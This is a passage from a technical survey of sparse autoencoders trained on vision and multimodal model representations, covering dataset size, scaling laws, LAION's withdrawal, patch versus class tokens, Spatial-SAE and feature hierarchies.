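| Olson and colleagues | 1.2 million, ImageNet | class token | 3 | DINOv2, CLIP, ResNet |
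| Papadimitriou and colleagues | about 0.12 million, COCO | final vectors of images and captions, 600,000 in all | not stated | CLIP, SigLIP, SigLIP 2, AIMv2 |
| Rajaram and colleagues | 1.2 million, ShareGPT4V | about 1,250 image and text tokens | not stated | LLaVA-NeXT |

VQAv2, a popular question-and-answer dataset for multimodal language models, also uses COCO photographs, so it mainly adds new text rather than new kinds of image.

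CLIP-Scope's 4.5 million images are about 0.2 per cent of LAION-2B. ImageNet is about 0.3 per cent the size of OpenAI's CLIP training set, and COCO about 0.03 per cent. Some dictionaries are trained on far fewer images. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026), for example, trains SAEs for SigLIP and DINOv2 on the tokens of 4,000 images.

Such a small share may not matter for common concepts, because something that appears in one web image per thousand still appears about 1,000 times in a random million. It does matter for rare concepts and for kinds of image missing from the smaller set.

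*Sparse CLIP* avoids the gap by having no separate dictionary. It builds sparsity into the dual encoder's training, so the sparse directions and the model are learned from the same pairs. Its small-scale experiments used 16,384 dimensions and made 30 passes over about 15 million MetaCLIP pairs. The method requires training a new model, so it does not help to interpret an existing one.

### Why the original LAION-5B is no longer available

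LAION distributes links and captions, and users download the pictures themselves. In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory found that some of the links in LAION-5B led to suspected child sexual abuse material. LAION withdrew the dataset on 19 December 2023. 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online After Being ‘Cleaned’* reports more than 3,000 suspected instances, while LAION (2024) reports that Thiel had confirmed 1,008 links as live.

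LAION then compared the whole dataset with lists of digital fingerprints from child-protection organisations and removed 2,236 matching links, many of them probably dead. In August 2024 it published a replacement, Re-LAION-5B, with 5.53 billion pairs. The "research" version also leaves out about 65 million pairs that automatic filters marked as suspicious, and the "research-safe" version leaves out about 176 million, including most sexually explicit images.

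In June 2026, LAION's page for the English part offered the research-safe version, and users had to share contact details and accept conditions before downloading it. Hugging Face, the site that hosts the files, has blocked a copy of the original, and its notice directs users to the replacement.

CLIP models trained before the withdrawal learned partly from images that the research-safe version excludes. The models may well represent features of those images, but a new dictionary trained on the research-safe version will have few examples from which to learn them.

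Links also stop working over time, so two groups that download the same list in different years get different images. *Towards the Connection between Activation Sparsity and Flat Minima* (2026) used only about 43 million images from LAION-400M, partly to save computing power and partly because some online resources were inaccessible.

### Different representations and repeated ones

A figure such as "1.2 billion training tokens" can mean either the number of different representations in the training set, $U$, or the total number presented to the SAE during training, counting repeats, $N$. If training passes over the set $E$ times, then $N = E \times U$.

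For CLIP-Scope, the number of distinct tokens and the number of token presentations are about equal, because 4.5 million images with 257 tokens each make 1.2 billion tokens. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* reports 100,000 training steps of 4,096 class tokens each, or 410 million presentations. ImageNet has only 1.28 million images, so each class token came up about 320 times. Olson and colleagues also used ImageNet class tokens but made only three passes, or 3.6 million presentations, less than a hundredth of that paper's total.

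The main text of *From Flat to Hierarchical* gives about 25 billion training tokens for one DINOv2 dictionary, but the appendix gives 16.9 billion, which matches 1.3 million images × 261 tokens per image × 50 passes. Both figures are far larger than CLIP-Scope's 1.2 billion tokens, although the DINOv2 dictionary used less than a third as many images as CLIP-Scope.

Altered copies of images add more variety to the training data than exact repeats, but less than new images. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) describes SAEs trained on Waterbirds, a dataset of birds against land and water backgrounds, along with copies of its images that were rotated, cropped, mirrored or given stronger contrast. The encoder computes a slightly different vector for each copy, but the copies add no new bird species.

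### What CLIP-Scope got from one pass

The CLIP-Scope SAEs use the TopK rule with 32 active features out of 65,536. Their explained variance ranges from 64 per cent at layer 8 to 76 per cent at layer 2. Ewington-Pitsos and Goyal calculate explained variance a little differently from the $R^2$ defined earlier. They compare each token's error with the spread of that token's own coordinates, then average over tokens, so small differences from other dictionaries mean little.

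Almost no features died. The worst layer had about 60 that were inactive over the last 10 million tokens. But the class token is only one of 257 tokens, and most features seem to represent the patches. Ewington-Pitsos and Goyal ran 500,000 images through each SAE and looked at its first 2,048 features. At layer 2, only two of these were active on the class tokens of at least 10 images. At layer 20, about 20 per cent were. For comparison, *From What to How* uses a loss that gives the class token as much weight as all the patches together.

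Ewington-Pitsos and Goyal also ran an automated check on whether features respond to recognisable things. They gave GPT-4o the top nine images for each of two features and asked it to match a further image to the right set. It was correct 91 per cent of the time at layer 20 and 73 per cent at layer 11, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Too few features were active on class tokens in layers 2, 5 and 8 for a fair score. In their announcement, *A suite of Vision Sparse Autoencoders*, they write that none of this demonstrates anything "to a high degree of rigor".

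CLIP-Scope includes SAE checkpoints saved about every 100 million training tokens. These show how an SAE improves over a run, but not whether 4.5 million images were necessary, because later checkpoints have both seen more images and trained for longer.

### The chance of missing a rare concept

Suppose a concept appears in a fraction $p$ of images, and the training set is a random sample of $U$ independent images. The chance that one image lacks the concept is $1-p$, so the chance that all of them lack it is

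$$(1-p)^U \approx e^{-pU}.$$

For a concept found in one image per million, $p$ is $10^{-6}$. If we treat each training set in this section as a random sample of the web, the formula gives the following chances for each set size.

| Images | Expected number with the concept | Chance that the concept is missing |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 0.004 | 0.996 |
| 120,000 | 0.12 | 0.89 |
| 1 million | 1 | 0.37 |
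| 1.28 million | 1.28 | 0.28 |
| 4.5 million | 4.5 | 0.01 |

The model, by contrast, would have met the concept about 400 times in a collection of 400 million, and about 2,000 times in LAION-2B.

Repeated passes over a set that lacks the concept do not help. One example is also unlikely to be enough to learn a direction and a threshold. If learning took 10 examples (an arbitrary number), even a set of 4.5 million images would have only about a 2 per cent chance of containing enough.

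To estimate whether a concept is present at all, $U$ should be the number of images, or fewer if the collection contains near-duplicates. CLIP-Scope's 1.2 billion tokens would be the wrong value because patches from the same image are not independent. If a picture has no giraffe, none of its 256 patches shows one. When a concept is present, its patches are still useful for training because they show it in slightly different forms.

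A concept that is present in the data may still fail to get a feature of its own. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, treat training as a problem of sharing out a limited number of features. If concept $i$ occurs with frequency $p_i$ and the dictionary devotes $n_i$ features to it, the total loss in their model is

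$$\sum_i p_i\, L_i(n_i), \qquad \sum_i n_i = c,$$

where $L_i(n_i)$ is the loss that remains when the concept occurs, and $c$ is the dictionary's width. If each concept is simply present or absent, the first feature removes most of its loss and a second adds nothing. The best dictionary then covers the $c$ most frequent concepts and omits the rest, so rare concepts need a wide dictionary as well as a large dataset.

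Some concepts, such as an object's hue, vary continuously. An SAE may keep lowering its loss on such a concept by dividing the range among more and more features. In one of Michaud and colleagues' simulations, a single common concept of this kind took up so many features that a dictionary of 100 million covered only 3 million concepts. They leave open whether real SAEs behave this way. When their artificial concept also varied in strength, the SAEs stopped subdividing it early.

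Researchers could also select training representations for variety instead of at random. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, tried this on three language models by repeatedly adding the representation farthest from those already chosen. In 79 per cent of comparisons, the resulting features scored better on automated tests of their descriptions, but random samples gave better reconstructions. The reconstruction result fits the loss formula, which gives common concepts the most weight. However, the selection also favoured vectors of unusual length, so it did not simply add rare concepts.

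### A scaling law for different representations

Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, separated the effects of $U$ and $N$ by holding $N$ fixed and varying $U$. They trained 96 BatchTopK SAEs, with 32 active features on average, on text representations from layer 15 of the language model Llama-3.1 8B. The SAEs covered every combination of four widths, three budgets ($N$ of 128 million, 640 million and 1.28 billion) and eight values of $U$ per budget. These values ranged from $N$, where every presentation was new, down to $N/128$, where the SAE passed over the same set 128 times.

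Explained variance on a million held-out tokens rose steeply at first with $U$, the number of different representations, and then levelled off. For the narrowest dictionary and the smallest budget, it rose from 58.0 per cent with 1 million representations to 63.9 per cent with 128 million, but 8 million were enough to come within half a percentage point of the best result. Koriagin and colleagues use this half-point margin to decide how many representations are enough. The table gives the best explained variance in each setting, the smallest tested $U$ within the margin, and the next step up in the grid.

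| Width | $N$ = 128 million | $N$ = 640 million | $N$ = 1.28 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 63.9%; 8–16 million | 65.2%; 20–40 million | 65.3%; 20–40 million |
| 32,000 | 66.1%; 16–32 million | 68.0%; 40–80 million | 68.1%; 40–80 million |
| 64,000 | 66.5%; 16–32 million | 70.0%; 80–160 million | 70.3%; 80–160 million |
| 128,000 | 67.3%; 16–32 million | 71.1%; 80–160 million | 72.0%; 160–320 million |

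At the largest budget, doubling the width doubles the number of different representations needed. Doubling the budget from 640 million to 1.28 billion does not change this number for the three narrower dictionaries. Longer training can therefore repeat the same data more often. The smallest sufficient set takes between 8 and 64 times less space than storing a new representation for every presentation.

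Koriagin and colleagues summarise the grid in a formula that discounts repeated data. If $R = N/U - 1$ is the number of repetitions after the first pass, the data is worth as much as

$$N_{\text{eff}} = U\left[1 + R^*\left(1 - e^{-R/R^*}\right)\right]$$

new representations. When $R$ is much smaller than $R^*$, a repetition is nearly as good as new data, and when it is much larger, further repetition adds almost nothing. With the width $w$ in thousands of features and $N_{\text{eff}}$ in millions, the fitted law is

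$$R^2 = 0.760 - 0.328\,w^{-0.486} - 0.440\,N_{\text{eff}}^{-0.477}, \qquad R^* = 103.3\,w^{-0.526}.$$

The first subtracted term is the $R^2$ lost to limited width, and the second is the $R^2$ lost to limited data. For example, a dictionary of 64,000 features has an $R^*$ of about 11.6. With a budget of 1.28 billion presentations and 80 million different representations, training makes 16 passes, and the data counts as about 750 million new representations. The predicted $R^2$ is 69.8 per cent, compared with 70.2 per cent if every presentation were new. With only 10 million different representations and 128 passes, the data counts as about 126 million new representations, and the predicted $R^2$ falls to 67.3 per cent.

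The typical error of the fit is about half a percentage point. The law predicted the result at the middle budget with an error of 0.3 points when fitted only to the smallest and largest budgets. The levelling-off also appeared in two other layers of Llama, in three Qwen3 models, with TopK and JumpReLU SAEs, and on mathematical text and Python code. The exact amounts are less certain because most settings had a single training run and the required amount depends on the margin. For Python code, a margin of a quarter point doubled the required set from 40 to 80 million, and a margin of one point halved it to 20 million.

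Explained variance is also a narrow measure of whether an SAE has had enough training data. Koriagin and colleagues ran other tests on 24 of the SAEs and found no sharp drop in performance at the recommended dataset sizes, although the best scores for automated descriptions sometimes needed two to four times more data. Feature absorption worsened with more varied data at two of the three SAE widths.

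Ghosh and colleagues compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with SAEs trained on 500 million. Reconstruction was already close with the smaller sets, but individual features differed more. In a BatchTopK SAE for Gemma 2 2B, only 2 per cent of features had a close match in the 500-million-token SAE after training on 5 million tokens, and 29 per cent after training on 50 million. A researcher who wants to draw conclusions from particular features therefore cannot decide how much training data is enough by finding where reconstruction stops improving.

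Koriagin and colleagues worked only with text, and no comparable table seems to exist for an image encoder. If their table applied unchanged, a dictionary of about 64,000 features would need 80 to 160 million different representations. CLIP-Scope has far more than that, and so does ImageNet if patch tokens are used (over 300 million), but ImageNet's 1.28 million class tokens are far too few.

However, the comparison could be wrong in either direction. Neighbouring patches of sky are nearly identical, so 80 million patch tokens may contain less variety than 80 million text tokens. Each class token comes from a different image, so fewer may be enough. An experiment that fixed the number of presentations and varied the number of distinct images would settle this, and it would take little compute for class tokens.

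### Storage and computing time

CLIP-Scope's representations have 1,024 numbers each. At two bytes per number, storing the training data for one layer would take

$$1.2 \times 10^9 \times 1{,}024 \times 2 \text{ bytes} \approx 2.5 \text{ terabytes},$$

or about 20 terabytes for all eight layers. The class tokens alone would take only about 9 gigabytes per layer, and those of ImageNet 2.6 gigabytes, which fits in the memory of an ordinary laptop. Language models have longer vectors. LLaVA-NeXT's have 4,096 numbers, so the 1.5 billion tokens that Rajaram and colleagues used for each SAE would come to about 12 terabytes.

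This is where repeating data saves the most. In the most favourable case in Koriagin and colleagues' grid, storage falls from 10.5 terabytes to 164 gigabytes. The alternative is to store nothing and run the model again whenever training needs a representation. Let $C_{\text{gen}}$ be the cost of computing one representation with the model, and $C_{\text{SAE}}$ the cost of one SAE training update on it. Computing everything afresh then costs

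$$\frac{N\,(C_{\text{gen}} + C_{\text{SAE}})}{U\,C_{\text{gen}} + N\,C_{\text{SAE}}}$$

times as much as storing $U$ representations and repeating them. With 16 passes, this ratio is about 1.9 if the two costs are equal, and about 6.8 if the model is ten times as expensive as the SAE. Koriagin and colleagues did not measure actual running times.

For class tokens, running the encoder takes an especially large share of the compute, because it has to process all 257 tokens of an image to produce one usable vector. That vector takes only two kilobytes to store, so it makes sense to make hundreds of passes over stored ImageNet class tokens, even though the repeats add no variety.

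A small laboratory can train a sparse autoencoder (SAE). *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* reports using one NVIDIA A100, a data-centre graphics card. In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), training an SAE for a vision model took around 12 hours on two RTX 3090s, both consumer cards.

### What ImageNet leaves out

The formula for missing concepts assumes a random sample of the images that the model learned from, and ImageNet is far from that. Its photographs illustrate 1,000 classes, mostly animals and objects, including more than a hundred dog breeds. It has few drawings and no classes for emotions, maps or charts.

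People, roads and shop signs still appear in the background of many ImageNet photographs, so an SAE can learn features for them. But the photographs were collected by searching for objects, so how often other things appear is incidental. For example, a dictionary trained on ImageNet will have many features for telling terriers apart, but it probably has few examples of handwriting to learn from, and CLIP's "iPod" mistake involved a handwritten note.

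ImageNet has class labels but no captions. Dictionaries for the space shared by images and text need both kinds of input, which is one reason to use LAION or COCO.

Some researchers instead match the data to a narrow question. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* includes SAEs trained on CelebA, a set of celebrity faces. For a version of CLIP specialised in skin lesions, *From What to How* replaces ImageNet with photographs from three editions of the ISIC skin-image collection. Rajaram and colleagues say they used paired images and text because earlier evidence from language models suggests that the features an SAE learns depend heavily on its dataset.

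### Dictionaries on unfamiliar images

Olson and colleagues tested whether features learned from ImageNet remain useful on other images. For each encoder, they trained one linear classifier on the original vectors and another on the SAE's activations, both with ImageNet labels. They tested the classifiers on the same classes in new photographs (ImageNet-V2), pencil sketches (ImageNet-Sketch), photographs chosen because classifiers get them wrong (ImageNet-A), and paintings, cartoons and sculptures (ImageNet-R). The table gives accuracy in per cent, first with the original vectors and then with the SAE's activations.

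| Encoder | ImageNet | New photographs | Sketches | Difficult photographs | Art |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 83.2 → 83.8 | 75.0 → 75.5 | 62.2 → 63.4 | 58.2 → 61.8 | 75.2 → 66.3 |
| CLIP | 79.7 → 81.9 | 70.2 → 72.5 | 53.5 → 53.8 | 42.1 → 39.6 | 57.5 → 55.8 |
| ResNet | 80.1 → 78.3 | 68.6 → 66.4 | 28.8 → 25.4 | 5.0 → 2.6 | 27.3 → 23.2 |

The results are mixed, although Olson and colleagues describe them as an improvement in generalisation. The SAE helps CLIP on ordinary photographs but hurts it on difficult ones and on art. It helps DINOv2 on everything except art, where accuracy falls by almost 9 points. The lack of art in ImageNet cannot fully explain the losses on art, since accuracy on sketches rose slightly. Olson and colleagues also say that more careful tuning might have improved the classifiers on the original vectors, so gains of a point or less are weak evidence that the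 SAE helps.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, removed a concept from the training data. They trained SAEs on vectors that DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, computes for ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes, then trained again without one class, tench (a fish). The encoder stayed the same, so any difference came from the SAEs' training data.

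F1 measures how well the active features identified tench. It ranges from 0 to 1 and is high only if the features find most of the tench pictures and few others. When the training data included tench, a single feature of a TopK SAE reached 0.98. Without tench in the training data, the best combination of features reached 0.80. For ReLU SAEs, the score fell from 0.87 to 0.74. The combination that scored 0.74 found only 61 per cent of the tench images, although 94 per cent of the images it picked out were tench. Scores for the other nine classes hardly changed.

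So an SAE can partly assemble a missing concept from features it learned elsewhere. It might do worse on a subtler concept, since tench was the easiest of the ten classes to separate in DINOv3's vectors. The missing concept also no longer has a feature of its own, so someone who looks through the features one by one would probably not find it, even though the encoder represents it clearly.

Some information is hard to recover from the features even when the training data is complete. On the same ten classes, a supervised linear classifier on the original vectors reached an F1 of 0.998, while the best combinations of SAE features reached 0.897 for TopK and 0.752 for ReLU. The comparison favours the classifier, because Zhang and colleagues trained it with labels and scored it on its training images. It could also weigh every coordinate, whereas a combination of features counted an image as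 a match only if all the chosen features were active, and ignored how strongly. The gap is therefore an upper estimate of how much information the dictionaries lose.

Rajaram and colleagues saw a much more severe failure in LLaVA-NeXT when they replaced the model's internal vectors with SAE reconstructions and gave it multiple-choice questions about images. Accuracy fell slightly when they replaced only the vectors at image tokens. When they also replaced those at text tokens, it fell almost to chance, and the model stopped giving coherent answers. Yet on held-out captions, the same kind of replacement had preserved the model's predictions fairly well.

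They attribute this to the SAEs having learned from captions with simple instructions, while the questions were a different kind of text. This is plausible, but they did not test it by training an SAE on questions, such as those in VQAv2. The SAEs also used only about five active features per token, which may be enough for a caption but too few for a question with several possible answers.

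## Features inside the image encoder

Researchers attaching a dictionary to an image encoder can choose both the layer and the kind of token. These choices affect what the features respond to, how many are active at once, and whether they can show where something is in a picture.

### Class tokens and patch tokens

*Prisma* (Joseph, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) provides software for studying image encoders and more than 80 trained SAEs. The SAEs cover all 12 layers of a base-size CLIP encoder and of DINO, an image-only encoder. Each SAE has 49,152 features and was trained on one pass over ImageNet. The CLIP SAEs come in separate sets for class tokens, patch tokens, and both together. This version of CLIP divides each image into only 49 patches, which with the class token makes 50 tokens.

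In early layers, the class token has gathered little information for a dictionary to capture. The table shows how this changes with depth in the ReLU SAEs, with layers numbered 0 to 11. The second column comes from SAEs trained only on class tokens, and the last two come from SAEs trained on all tokens.

| Layer | Share of features in use | Active features per class token | Active features per token, all tokens |
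|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8% | 27 | 1,508 |
| 4 | 15.8% | 157 | 2,068 |
| 7 | 51.7% | 494 | 1,688 |
| 9 | 93.7% | 1,053 | 1,534 |
| 11 | 100.0% | 1,189 | 1,405 |

The average over all tokens, most of which are patch tokens, shows no such rise. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* reports that the class token goes from activating few features to activating many at around layers 6 and 7. It also reports that patches near the centre of the image activate more features than those at the edge, at every layer. This is plausible for ImageNet, where the subject is usually in the middle.

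A class-token dictionary is most useful in late layers, where it gives one list of features for the whole picture. It cannot show where anything is in the picture, so researchers need patch tokens for that.

### Maps of where a feature is active

In *Sparse autoencoders reveal selective remapping of visual concepts during adaptation*, Lim, Choi and colleagues (2024) trained an SAE called PatchSAE on all the tokens after the eleventh of 12 layers in a CLIP encoder, which divides each image into a 14 × 14 grid of patches. Laying a feature's 196 patch activations over the image shows where the feature is active. To describe a whole image, they count the patches on which each feature's activation exceeds a small threshold. Large things therefore score higher than small ones, no matter how strongly the small ones activate their features.

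One feature was active on the bird in two differently styled pictures of hens, while others were active on details found in only one of the pictures, such as a yellow area or a net. Another feature responded to the printed word "milk". Many features were harder to interpret, especially those that were rarely and weakly active and for which the images that activated them most had many different ImageNet labels.

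These maps show which tokens carry a concept, but by layer 11 attention has moved a lot of information between tokens. A patch can activate a feature because of something elsewhere in the image, so the map is only a rough guide to which pixels matter.

Lim and colleagues also used PatchSAE to study adaptation by comparing CLIP with MaPLe, which adds a few learned tokens to CLIP without changing its weights. On a set of flower photographs, MaPLe raised accuracy from 56 to 88 per cent on the classes used for adaptation, but the features most active for each class hardly changed. About 11 features per class ranked highly both before and after adaptation, and almost none entered or left that group. Satellite images were the main exception, with about four new features per class. The researchers conclude that adaptation mostly connects existing concepts to the right classes. But PatchSAE learned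 its dictionary from the original CLIP, so it has no feature for a direction that appears only after adaptation.

### From colours to scenes

For *VisualScratchpad*, a tool for inspecting multimodal language models, the same group trained SAEs at six depths of the large CLIP encoder. The SAEs use patch tokens from ImageNet and have 32,768 features each. Lim, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *VisualScratchpad*, describe a progression:

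| Layers (of 0–23) | Typical features |
|---|---|
| Early (from layer 2) | colours, simple textures, position in the picture |
| Middle | objects, their shapes and patterns |
| Late (up to layer 22) | scenes and events |

They write that this agrees with what they saw in PatchSAE. However, they judged it from example images and did not count the features of each kind in each layer, so it is unclear how sharp the progression is or whether colour features persist in late layers. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* provides some indirect support, since suppressing features to improve classification worked best at layer 2 for land and water backgrounds and at layers 7 and 8 for blond hair.

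VisualScratchpad links the features to words in the prompt or output of a model such as LLaVA-NeXT. For each word, it averages the language model's attention to each image patch over all layers and heads. If $\alpha_i$ is the average for patch $i$, feature $k$ gets the score $\sum_i \alpha_i z_{ik}$, so features active on the patches that receive the most attention rank higher.

Lim and colleagues used these scores, with features from layer 18, to examine wrong or one-sided answers. In one case, LLaVA-NeXT answered that a cup was on a surface when a gloved hand was holding it. The model was attending to the hand, and glove features were active. It answered correctly once the question mentioned "a hand with a mitten". In another case, it described an elderly person with a walking frame as sitting, and removing features for sitting and wheelchairs changed the answer to "standing". For a drawing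 that can be seen as a duck or a rabbit, weakening the duck features and strengthening the rabbit features changed the description to a rabbit.

These are three chosen examples, so they show what can go wrong but not how often. The glove case is the weakest evidence about features, because the new question gave the model a hint and nobody changed a feature.

### Why so many features are active

SAEs for the language model GPT-2 Small typically have between 12 and 74 active features per token. Joseph and colleagues report more than 500 per patch in CLIP at a comparable explained variance, and many of their SAEs have over 1,000. They offer four possible explanations:

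- Images may contain more information than text, spread more evenly.
- CLIP uses 50 tokens for an image, while GPT-2 can take 1,024 tokens of text. With about 20 times fewer tokens, each has to hold more, and 500 features per token would correspond to about 25.
- Class tokens and patch tokens do different jobs. A late class token sums up the whole picture and may need more features.
- Researchers developed the training methods for language models, and methods designed for images might find sparser codes.

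Joseph and colleagues did not run an experiment to distinguish between these explanations. Comparing CLIP models with different patch sizes could test the second, although equating one image with a full GPT-2 context is arbitrary.

Their own results suggest that training accounts for much of the difference. In the patch-token set, 11 of the 12 ReLU SAEs have a very weak L1 penalty (a weight of $3 \times 10^{-7}$ or less) and between about 760 and 1,010 active features. The SAE for layer 10 has a weight of $10^{-4}$ and only 89 active features, but it still explains 72 per cent of the variance, compared with 99 per cent for the others. For class tokens at layer 11, a ReLU SAE explains 65 per cent of the variance with 386 features, while a TopK SAE explains 84 per cent with 64.

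The 1,000 active features outnumber the 768 dimensions of the vector they describe, as active features also do in the Matryoshka SAEs of Zaigrajew and colleagues. However, Joseph and colleagues still found polysemantic features in their TopK SAEs with 64 and 128 active features, and they suspect that more may be necessary. It is not yet known how many active features an image token needs.

### When a reconstruction lowers the loss

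Replacing CLIP's vectors with PatchSAE's imperfect reconstructions lowers the model's accuracy on ImageNet from 68.3 to 64.8 per cent, as one would expect. But Joseph and colleagues found several layers at which using SAE reconstructions reduced a model's loss. The effect was clearest in CLIP for TopK SAEs on class tokens, where it appeared at layer 7 and grew with depth. At layer 11, the loss fell from 6.7622 to 6.7578. Hugo Fry had earlier seen a similar drop in loss at CLIP's final layer.

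Joseph and colleagues suggest only one explanation, denoising, in which the SAE discards parts of the vector that interfere with classification. They did not test this explanation and call the mechanism unclear.

The size of the loss points to a less interesting possibility for CLIP. Guessing among 1,000 classes gives a loss of $\ln 1000 \approx 6.908$, so 6.762 is barely better than chance, which is far too poor for a working CLIP model. The likely reason is that the calculation used plain cosine similarities and left out CLIP's learned scale $e^t$. In that case,

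$$\text{loss} \approx \ln 1000 - (\text{similarity to the correct class} - \text{average similarity to all classes}).$$

The reconstruction then raised the correct class's lead over the average from about 0.146 to 0.150, or 3 per cent. This could happen without changing any of CLIP's answers. If the SAE drops a part of the vector that is unrelated to every class name, scaling the remaining vector to length one raises all the similarities by the same percentage and leaves their order unchanged. Measuring accuracy as well as loss would show whether CLIP classifies better.

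This argument does not obviously apply to DINO, whose losses are on a more ordinary scale. DINO's loss fell at five of the 12 layers, with the largest drop at layer 7 (from 1.885 to 1.869), and rose at the other seven. At CLIP's layer 11, both kinds of ReLU SAE that include the class token raised the loss, which is consistent with PatchSAE, also a ReLU SAE. So whether the loss improves depends on the SAE as well as the layer.

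### Objects split between features

All the SAEs described so far process each patch independently. The loss is a sum over patches, so shuffling a picture's patches would leave it unchanged. Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026), in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, argue that independence is a poor assumption for images, because objects and surfaces usually cover many neighbouring patches. They found this structure in DINOv2's vectors too, where a patch's neighbours predict its vector better than an equal number of random patches from the same picture do.

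If a dog covers the middle four patches in a row of six, an SAE could use one dog feature on all four, or alternate between two features, using one on the second and fourth patches and the other on the third and fifth. Both solutions have one active feature per patch. If they reconstruct the vectors equally well, the training objective of an ordinary SAE does not favour the first, and if the second reconstructs them slightly better, the objective favours the second. In the second solution, each feature's map has gaps, so a person looking for the dog sees only scattered pieces.

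The remedy, Spatial-SAE, adds a cost for such patterns. It divides the activations on patch $i$ into a smooth part $s_i$, which should resemble that of the neighbouring patches, and a local part $r_i$, which is for edges and small objects. Apart from constant factors and the usual sparsity rule, the loss is

$$\sum_i \Big\lVert a_i - \sum_k (s_{ik} + r_{ik})\, d_k \Big\rVert^2 + \mu \Big[ \sum_{i \sim j} \lVert s_i - s_j \rVert^2 + \kappa \sum_i \lVert r_i \rVert^2 - \sum_{i \sim j} \lVert r_i - r_j \rVert^2 \Big],$$

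where $i \sim j$ runs over pairs of neighbouring patches and $\kappa$ is large enough to keep the local terms from becoming negative. In the example, let every active feature have strength 1 and count only adjacent patches as neighbours. The single dog feature changes value twice along the row, at the two ends of the dog, and costs 2. Each alternating feature changes value four times, so together they cost 8.

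The encoder estimates the smooth part from up to 12 surrounding patches, without using the patch itself. It then subtracts this reconstruction and computes the local part from what remains. Each part has its own share of the dictionary. In the TopK version, 14 of the 16 active features are smooth and two are local.

Mencattini and colleagues trained dictionaries of 3,072 features on the patch tokens of DINOv2's final layer, using ADE20K, a set of photographs with a label for every pixel. For each labelled class, they found the feature whose map had the highest F1 against the labelled area. They normalised this score by dividing it by the F1 of a linear classifier trained on the same vectors, then averaged over the classes the classifier could identify reliably. A normalised F1 of 100 would mean that single features match the classifier. The table compares ordinary SAEs with Spatial-SAEs at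 about 16 active features per patch.

| Sparsity rule | Normalised F1 | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 57.5 → 65.4 | 70.4% → 52.4% |
| BatchTopK | 55.9 → 60.3 | 69.2% → 52.4% |
| JumpReLU | 52.1 → 56.7 | 52.2% → 41.4% |
| ReLU | 50.5 → 55.5 | 53.7% → 39.1% |

They also measured region coherence, which is how much more similar the activations of two patches are when the patches lie in the same labelled region than when they lie the same distance apart in different regions. For TopK, it rose from 15.5 to 25.9 on a scale where 100 is a cosine similarity of 1. A language model that was not told which SAE had produced each map rated Spatial-SAE's maps higher under all four rules.

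Spatial-SAE reconstructs much less accurately than an ordinary SAE. Mencattini and colleagues show that it loses mainly fine detail, and they argue that better reconstruction can itself encourage polysemantic features. Their results also show, however, that its advantage in F1 disappears at equal reconstruction. A TopK Spatial-SAE needs 256 active features to explain 69.1 per cent of the variance, and its normalised F1 is then 57.3, about the same as that of the ordinary SAE with 16. Giving up reconstruction accuracy does raise F1 more with Spatial-SAE than with an ordinary TopK SAE, whose F1 rises only to 58.0 when it is cut to eight active features.

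Smoothing alone does not explain the improvement. At the chosen penalty strength, a version with a single smoothed code scored about 6 points lower on normalised F1 than the two-part version. Making the penalty 100 times stronger raised region coherence by about another 16 points, but normalised F1 fell sharply. A feature can therefore cover a coherent region without corresponding to anything in particular.

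The F1 score is also limited because it uses only images that contain the class, so the score of a "sky" feature doesn't fall if the feature is also active on white walls in indoor pictures. The language model partly covers this gap by also rating whether the seven images that activate a feature most strongly show the same thing. Mencattini and colleagues repeated the test on a second labelled dataset, but only with DINOv2. CLIP's patch dictionaries use the same independent loss, but no one has tested whether they fragment objects as badly.

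### Do the features form hierarchies?

Besides fragmenting across space, a concept can be split between levels of generality through absorption, described earlier, as when a poodle feature fires in place of the dog feature. Matryoshka SAEs are meant to prevent this and produce general features with specific ones below them. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) tested both kinds of Matryoshka SAE against a plain TopK SAE and three other designs. They used whole-image vectors from CLIP and DINOv2, and image-token vectors from the multimodal model Gemma 4, taken from layer 26 of its language model rather than from its image encoder. Each dictionary had about 6,144 features, with 64 active at evaluation.

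Most of these SAEs do not state which feature is above which, so Grandien and colleagues worked it out from the activations. They placed feature $p$ above feature $c$ if

$$\frac{\sum_{x:\, p \text{ and } c \text{ active}} z_c(x)}{\sum_{x:\, c \text{ active}} z_c(x)} \ge 0.9,$$

that is, if $p$ is active nearly whenever $c$ is, with strong activations of $c$ counting more. They then removed very small groups, features with too many others below them, and redundant links. The table gives the number of features in the resulting hierarchy, followed by the number at the third level or deeper, averaged over three training runs.

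| SAE | CLIP | DINOv2 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain TopK | 2,120; 80 | 833; 102 | 854; 28 |
| Matryoshka, nested dictionary | 1,012; 2 | 428; 0 | 639; 14 |
| Matryoshka, nested sparsity | 3,341; 1,147 | 1,976; 315 | 2,905; 588 |

The nested-dictionary Matryoshka autoencoder has fewer features in its hierarchy than plain TopK, and almost none below the second level. Its features are mostly general, and on CLIP a lower feature is more general than the one above it about as often as it is more specific. This is consistent with the test on species photographs, where the order of the groups only roughly matched the biological classification. Even so, Grandien and colleagues found that both kinds of Matryoshka autoencoder coordinate general and specific features better than plain TopK does.

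The deepest hierarchies come from nested-sparsity dictionaries, which Zaigrajew and colleagues had tested on CLIP with far more active features. One hierarchy has a bird feature above a chicken feature, with roosters, hens and eggs below that. It also puts angels under birds, presumably because of the wings. Another puts swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiard tables under "pool". This grouping makes sense only because of the English word, and it probably reflects CLIP's training on captions. Some of the depth is repetition, since about 1,700 features on CLIP share more than half of their active images with another feature under the same parent.

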